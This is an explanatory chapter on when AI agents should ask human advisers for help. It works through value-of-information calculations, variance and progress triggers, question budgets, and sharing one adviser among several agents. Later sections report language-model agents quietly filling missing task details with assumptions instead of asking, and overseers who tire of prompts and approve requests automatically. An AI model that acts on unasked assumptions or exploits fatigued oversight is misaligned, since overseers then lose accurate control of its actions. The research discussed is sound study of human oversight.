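The assumption that the agent recognises unfamiliar situations may be the hardest to satisfy. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent measures distances perfectly and observes the full state. They compare the first assumption to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. The delivery robot on its usual short route fails to meet the second. A wet corridor looks the same to it as the dry one for which it already has an answer, so it measures a distance of zero and doesn't ask for help.

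### Caution without an adviser

An agent might also learn to be careful by itself. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) trained agents on one set of situations, then tested them in new ones without further feedback. In the first task, the agent saw 60,000 images of handwritten digits. It earned 1 point for choosing the right digit and nothing for a wrong one. An eleventh action, which we can think of as asking for help, always earned 0.25, but nobody told the agent that this action was safe.

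Their method trains many neural networks to predict the reward of each action. The networks' predictions are similar for familiar images but often differ for new ones. Suppose four networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 and 0 for calling a picture of a boot a "5". The average is 0.4, so an ordinary agent makes this guess instead of asking for help, which earns 0.25. An agent that uses the lowest prediction asks for help. In general, the method draws $N$ networks at random and trains the policy to increase the average reward predicted by the $k$ networks that give it the lowest rewards.

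With $k=1$ and $N=20$, the agent labelled digits almost as accurately as less cautious agents and asked for help with fewer than 2% of them. When it worked out a separate policy for each new image, it asked for help with 89% of pictures of clothes and 68% of letters. When it had to find one policy for a whole set of images, it asked for help with only 29% of pictures of clothes. An agent that ignored the disagreement asked for help with less than 2% of pictures of clothes in the original task.

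The letters the cautious agent failed to ask about, such as "o" and "s", look like digits. The rule of asking in unfamiliar situations would fail in the same way, because the agent has no reason to ask about something new that looks like something it knows.

In a later task, help was sometimes unavailable, and pressing the button at those times was the worst choice. The cautious agents never did so, and chose labels that carried a smaller penalty if wrong. In a simulated driving task, the agents met obstacles only beside the road during training. When obstacles appeared on the road, the cautious agents drove more slowly and hit fewer of them, while the others almost always drove at full speed. Some of the learned reward functions extended the penalty for hitting an obstacle beside the road to hitting one on it, and the cautious agents took that penalty into account.

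This caution depends on experience. When the agent was trained on only 1% of the digit images, with some noise added to the rewards, making it more pessimistic didn't lead it to ask for help more, because the networks hadn't yet learned that asking brings a small but steady reward. The driving agents needed training data that included the penalty for collisions. The method also assumes that the agent knows where its actions lead and is unsure only about their rewards. The robot at the two doors doesn't fit this assumption, because it doesn't know what is behind them.

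Even a method that handled both kinds of uncertainty could not choose between those doors. If staying outside is safe, the most cautious policy is to stay there and never reach the corridor. If the robot has to go through a door, the worst case is the same for both.

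## Deciding when a question is worth asking

A robot that might fall down a staircase and be unable to recover has reason to ask its adviser, almost no matter how disruptive the interruption is. On an ordinary delivery, the robot can recover from a slip, so it has to compare how much her answer would help with how much the question would disrupt her other work.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose the floor on the short route is wet with probability one half, a wet floor causes a slip 40% of the time, and the robot counts the 20 points of damage. The short route is worth 6 points if the floor is dry and −2 if it is wet, which averages 2. The long route is always worth 2, so the robot can expect 2 points whichever route it picks. If it knew the state of the floor, it would take the short route on dry days and the long one on wet days, for an average of 4. The answer adds 2 points on average,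 so the question is worth asking if asking it uses up fewer than 2 points.

Decision theorists worked out this quantity, the value of information, in the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to agents built on language models. Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability that the agent gives to each possible fact $\theta$, and $U(\theta,a)$ the value of action $a$ if $\theta$ is true. Acting now is worth

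$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta,a)$$

If the agent asks question $q$ and hears answer $y$, its beliefs change to $b_y$. The value of the question is the average improvement over all possible answers:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y|q,b)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

The agent subtracts the cost of asking from each question's value, asks the best question if the result is positive, and otherwise acts.

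An answer that can't change the agent's choice is worth nothing, however unsure the agent is. If a slip did only 5 points of damage, the short route would be worth 4 points even on a wet floor, and the robot would take it whatever the adviser said.

Many systems use a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the floor is dry. The question is worth 0.04 points if 20 points of damage are at stake and 0.76 points, or 19 times as much, if 200 are at stake. The simpler rule treats both cases the same because the robot is equally confident in each.

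The calculated value of a question also depends on the reward function. A robot whose reward function doesn't account for slips calculates a value of 0 and never asks. Unreliable answers also lower the value. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, the value of the original question falls from 2 points to 1.2.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on guessing an animal, diagnosing a disease, choosing a flight and shopping from a vague request. A language model estimated the probabilities and predicted how the user would reply. The method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In a game that mixed animals (1 point for a correct guess) with diseases (10 points), it scored 14.14 when the penalty for asking was low, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. Designers still have to assign a value to each outcome and to the user's time, which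 is harder in a warehouse than in a game.

### Which doubt a question settles

The robot may be unsure about the world (whether the floor is wet), about the adviser's wishes (how much she minds a dent) or about its own ability (whether it can cross water without slipping). She knows her own wishes best and may know about the floor, but she may have no idea how well the robot's wheels grip.

A question that resolves one uncertainty can be worth little while another remains. Suppose the floor has a 50% chance of being wet, and the adviser is equally likely to value the damage from a slip at 20 points or 5. The short route is worth 3.5 on average, so the robot takes it.

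- Asking only about the floor is worth 0.5. If the floor is wet, the short route is worth 1 on average, and the robot switches to the long one.
- Asking only about the damage is worth 0, because neither answer gives the robot a reason to prefer the long route.
- Asking about both is worth 1.

If each question reduces the reward by 0.6, neither seems worth asking by itself. But the robot could ask about the floor first, and about the damage only if the floor is wet. Its reward would then average 3.6 after the deductions for questions, slightly more than the 3.5 it gets by asking nothing. Dong and colleagues' method evaluates only one question ahead, so it would miss this strategy.

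When the doubt is about the agent's ability, more facts may not help, but the adviser can still choose the action or take the controls. Researchers have designed several triggers for requesting this help.

### Low confidence and stalled progress

In *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Singi, He and colleagues had agents ask for help when they were unsure of eventual success, measuring this uncertainty by the variance of the return. If the short route earns 6 points with probability 0.8 and −14 with probability 0.2, the variance is 64. The long route always earns 2, so its variance is 0.

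The agent learns the variance alongside its ordinary action values. It keeps a second estimate, $M(s,a)$, of the average squared return. Squaring "the reward now plus the discounted return later" gives the recursion

$$M(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[r^2 + 2\gamma\, r\, Q(s',a') + \gamma^2 M(s',a')\big], \qquad \text{Var} = M - Q^2$$

(The paper omits the factor $r$ from the middle term, apparently a misprint.) The agent doesn't need an expert during training. After training, it follows the expert's action wherever the variance exceeds a threshold, and its own policy elsewhere.

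Singi and colleagues compared the variance method with an agent that learned when to ask by making requests during training, with a penalty for each one. In two grid worlds, one with traps and one with a risky shortcut, the agent's moves went in a random direction 55% of the time, while the expert's moves always worked. In a third, the agent could see only the 5-by-5 area around it. The variance method did about as well as the learned approach in the grid with traps, and better in the third grid when agents could make between about two and eight requests. The learned approach did better in the grid with the shortcut because it headed for places where it could get help, whereas the variance method avoided those places. But training each agent to learn when to ask took about 70,000 calls to the expert in the first two grids, which is more than any person would tolerate.

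High variance shows that the outcome could be good or bad, but not that help would improve it. If both of the delivery robot's routes were equally slippery and the adviser could only name a route, the variance would be high but her answer would be useless. A robot that is certain to fail has a variance of zero, so it wouldn't ask for help. Singi and colleagues' expert was always good, so their work doesn't reveal the problem of asking for help that can't improve the outcome.

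A lack of progress can also trigger a question. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and Anamika, 2025), the agent asks when its performance drops by more than a set amount or fails to improve for a set number of steps. It can ask only a limited number of questions and must wait after each one.

Muraleedharan and Anamika tested this on a simulated robot arm that learned to pick up a cube. Without help, the arm ended up succeeding 61% of the time. With help at every step, it always succeeded and used 26.6% of the question budget. Asking only when progress stalled also gave 100% success and used 13.2% of the budget. Asking at random gave the same success rate, used 12.6%, and earned slightly more reward than asking when progress stalled, after subtracting the penalty for questions. The researchers explain that the task was so simple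 that help was useful at almost any point. Their results support asking less often, but they don't show that stalled progress is a good moment to ask.

Progress is also a late signal, since a robot can improve steadily until the day it falls.

### Training an agent to request help

In *Self-Regulation and Requesting Interventions*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied language-model agents doing simulated household tasks from ambiguous instructions. They trained a model to predict the probability of success from each state, and the agent requested help whenever that probability was low. The help came from a stronger model or a search procedure rather than a person.

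Asking for help when predictions were low did no better than asking at random. On the harder tasks, with about one request per task, the agent succeeded 42.5% of the time when low predictions triggered the requests, compared with 47.5% when the requests were random. Help got the agent out of a difficult state, but it soon drifted back into difficulty after taking over again, so a useful trigger has to predict what will happen after the help ends.

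Min and colleagues therefore recorded what followed when agents did and didn't receive help at randomly chosen moments. From these records, they calculated the best times to ask at a given price $r$ per request. Roughly, the agent should ask if

$$\text{extra chance of success} > r \times \text{extra requests expected}$$

If each request carries a penalty of 0.1, a request that raises the chance of success by 0.2 but leads to 1.5 extra requests in total is worth making, because 0.2 is more than the total penalty of 0.15. If the agent exceeds its limit on requests, designers raise the penalty and recalculate which requests are worth making, without collecting new data. They then train a language model to imitate these decisions.

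The trained agent succeeded on 62.5% of the harder tasks while making an average of 1.0 request per task. An agent that received help at every step succeeded on 67.5% with 7.8 requests per task, and one without help succeeded on 30%. There were only 40 test tasks of each type, so the gap between 62.5% and 67.5% is two tasks. A lower penalty for asking led to more requests (2.2) but slightly less success (60%). Min and colleagues found that frequent help left the weaker agent in situations it had never seen in training, where it chose actions that weren't allowed.

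### Several agents sharing one adviser

Many agents may share one adviser, as robots in a warehouse might. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this situation with agents that each lack one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search the records for that information or do other parts of its task, and it can also submit a question to the adviser. The adviser is available with some probability and answers at most one question per period. While a question waits, the agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer.

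Searching becomes less promising with each failure, because failures suggest that the records don't contain the answer. If they contain it with probability $p$, and each search then finds it with probability $\alpha$, the chance that the next search succeeds after $k$ failures is

$$q(k) = \frac{p\,\alpha\,(1-\alpha)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-\alpha)^k}$$

Suppose a robot looks for a note about the floor in the cleaning log, with $p = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. Its chance of finding the note is 30% on the first search and, if it keeps failing, 21%, 14%, 8% and 4% on the next four. When it should stop searching and ask depends on the cost of interrupting the adviser. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples with these probabilities, an agent with no other work should ask at once if the interruption costs 1.5, after one failed search if it costs 3, and after three if it costs 8.

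In the model, having other work can be a reason for an agent to ask sooner. A busy agent loses nothing by waiting for an answer, whereas searching for it would take time from its other work. In one example, the chance that the adviser has to answer rises from 50% to 75% when one unit of other work is added. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses the adviser's time.

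Which question the adviser should answer first depends on all the questions waiting. Suppose robot A's delivery is urgent (each period of delay costs 4), and there is a 75% chance that the records contain its missing information. Robot B's delivery is less urgent (1), and the chance is 10%. Robot C's is the least urgent (0.5), and only the adviser can answer its question. She is always available, and one search is enough to find anything the records contain. The table gives the total expected cost.

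| Robots waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only robots A and B, she should answer A first because it is more urgent. When C joins, answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting for her, so it is better to answer B while A searches. The order reverses even though nothing about A or B has changed. Any score computed for each robot separately would rank A and B the same way in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them.

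Calculating the exact best plan soon becomes impractical as the number of tasks grows. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy solves the problem exactly for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. A pair's joint penalty minus the sum of its two separate penalties is the penalty for sharing the adviser. For example, suppose two agents can only wait for the adviser, who is available half the time, and their delays carry penalties of 4 and 1 per period. The agent with the smaller penalty waits two extra periods on average, so the sharing penalty is 2. The policy adds the single-task and sharing penalties to estimate the future total, then chooses the plan with the lowest estimate.

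On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks each, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and was at most 1.87% above it. Its cost was 18% lower than always asking about the most urgent task first, 31% lower than asking in random order and 29% lower than searching once before asking. But a version that planned each task carefully and ignored the others averaged only 1.24% above the optimum, so most of the saving in small groups comes from good decisions about individual tasks. Coordination mattered more in larger groups, and it reduced the cost by 12% with 48 tasks.

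The policy needs estimates of how often the adviser is available and how likely searches are to succeed. Errors in these estimates raised the average gap to at most 0.74%, although the worst case was 10% above the optimum. The model also assumes that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that an agent never acts on a guess. The delivery robot in the earlier example could always take the long route without asking, but an agent in this model has no such option. The model can therefore help to schedule necessary questions, but not to decide whether a question is necessary.

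Language-model agents also carried out purchasing tasks under the policy, with a program standing in for the person. The agents made no errors, and the policy had or tied for the lowest average cost in all four settings. Its advantage over planning each task alone was largest (11%) when the person was rarely available and search costs were high, but results varied widely across the ten cases in that setting.

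### A budget for interruptions

Designers can also limit the number of questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested such limits on eight language models in simulated customer service for shops, airlines and telecoms, and in online shopping. Another language model played the user and revealed preferences only when asked. Requests that company policy required, such as identity checks, didn't count towards the limit.

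Each question counted as 1 unit of the user's attention, plus up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable. A question is avoidable if, for example, the user has already answered it or the agent could look up the answer. The table compares agents under a budget with agents that could ask freely.

| Questions allowed | Cut in attention cost | Reward lost (out of 49.4 points) | Share of the gain from asking kept |
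|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

Agents with a limit on questions kept 86–94% of the total reward, but this overstates how well they did because agents that never asked already earned most of it. The last column is a better guide, and it shows that a limit of one question loses half the benefit of asking. Questions after the third added 1.8 points of reward per unit of attention, about half the usual rate. Whether to allow them depends on whether the user would give up about 2 points of reward to save one unit of attention.

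Telling the models to ask sparingly reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16%, so a firm limit seems necessary if the number of questions matters. But a limit doesn't ensure that the questions are useful. Zhang and colleagues had some agents check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers, which reduced the demand on attention by another 13% with little loss of reward. Without the record, checking made the agents perform slightly worse for the same demand on attention.

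In three models with the same budgets, their version of a value-of-information rule earned 4.6 fewer points at equal cost than a budget alone. But this version measured how much an answer would increase the agent's confidence rather than its reward, so it lacked the main advantage of Dong and colleagues' method. The result is therefore better evidence against using confidence as a substitute for value than against value-of-information rules.

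The models differed greatly in how much they gained from asking questions. When models could ask freely in the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. With a plausible penalty for using the user's attention, the three most efficient models did best with a budget of two or three questions and the other five with a budget of one. Budgets were also less useful in research tasks where the user held up to 20 hidden clues, because they reduced the attention penalty by only 16% and lowered scores by 3.1 points.

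To check the attention score, two people read 120 pairs of conversations. When both conversations had the same number of questions and the readers found one more tiring, they chose the one with the higher score 75% of the time. How avoidable the questions were predicted their judgements well, but the number of words hardly did. However, they were reading someone else's conversations, and a customer who has to answer the questions may feel differently.

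### The confident agent that never asks

An agent can correctly calculate a question's value from its beliefs and still not ask, because those beliefs are wrong. If the robot assigns a 99% probability to the floor being dry, it calculates that asking is worth 0.04 points. If the floor is in fact wet half the time, asking would gain it 2 points per trip.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) measured how often language models miss such gaps. They removed or muddled three to five essential details in each of 300 programming and database tasks. For example, a task might require the agent to count "quick" pit stops without defining "quick". Most gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. The agent could question a simulated person, who supplied a missing detail only when asked about it. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model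 solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database: all details given | Database: had to ask | Programming: all details given | Programming: had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The GPT models asked about fewer than 30% of the gaps and usually filled the rest with assumptions. Other models noticed more gaps but asked vague questions, or recognised that they were unsure and made the mistake anyway. An agent of this last kind needs a better rule for acting on its doubt, but such a rule would not help an agent that doesn't notice the gap.

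The test is strict because an agent must find every gap to pass. If it found each of four gaps with probability 0.6, it would find all four only 13% of the time. Trinh and colleagues also kept only tasks that models almost never solved by guessing, so a missed question probably does less harm in everyday work. Newer models may also be better at asking, as GPT-6 Astra's results in customer service suggest.

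To discourage agents from asking about everything, Trinh and colleagues combined two measures: precision, the share of questions that address a real gap, and recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolves. Their score is the harmonic mean,

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

An agent that resolves four of five gaps but needs 50 questions, only four of them relevant, scores 14.5%. A smaller model trained to raise this score asked better questions and solved more tasks, including tasks of a type it hadn't trained on. The score weights all gaps equally, which suits a test in which every gap causes failure. For a warehouse robot, though, knowing about a wet staircase should count for more than knowing about a preferred shelf.

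Records of real use also suggest that agents rarely ask. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of people working with coding agents, reports that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users pushed back after roughly 46% of their prompts. Asking first might have prevented some of this pushback, but people also push back because the agent made a plain error or because they changed their minds.

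### The agent that asks too often

Asking about everything can reduce the quality of the answers. Suppose the robot makes 20 deliveries a day, with a 50% chance of a wet floor on five of them and a 5% chance on the other 15. If it asks only about the five uncertain trips and the adviser checks the floor carefully, her answers are worth $5 \times 2 = 10$ points a day.

Now suppose the robot asks about all 20 trips, and she becomes so tired of the questions that only 80% of her answers are right. Her answers on the five uncertain trips are worth 6 points in total. If the robot still follows every answer, it loses 0.6 points on each of the other 15, mostly by taking the long way when the floor is dry. The total is $6 - 9 = -3$, so the robot does worse than if it had never asked. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly argues that sending people more of a coding agent's decisions can make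 the system less safe, because they tire and begin to approve requests automatically.

There is evidence that real users react this way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about coding agents and users' files. In 80 of them, people had let the agent act without approval, and some said they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't tell people what they needed to know. For example, a request to run an ordinary-looking setup script doesn't show what the script will do. The reports can't show how common the problem is among all users, and they provide clearer evidence that people switch the questions off than that they answer carelessly. The 80% in the warehouse example is only an assumption.

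Many users would rather have fewer, better-timed questions. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents and found that 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, while another two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Checking in at milestones lets the user deal with several questions at once, but the agent may already have made a serious mistake by then. If the delivery robot waited until the delivery point to check in, it would already have reached the wet floor.

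People may also oversee agents differently as they gain experience. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than others but interrupted the agent more often too. They may have moved from answering requests to watching for mistakes, which saves them many small decisions but only works if they notice a mistake in time to stop it.
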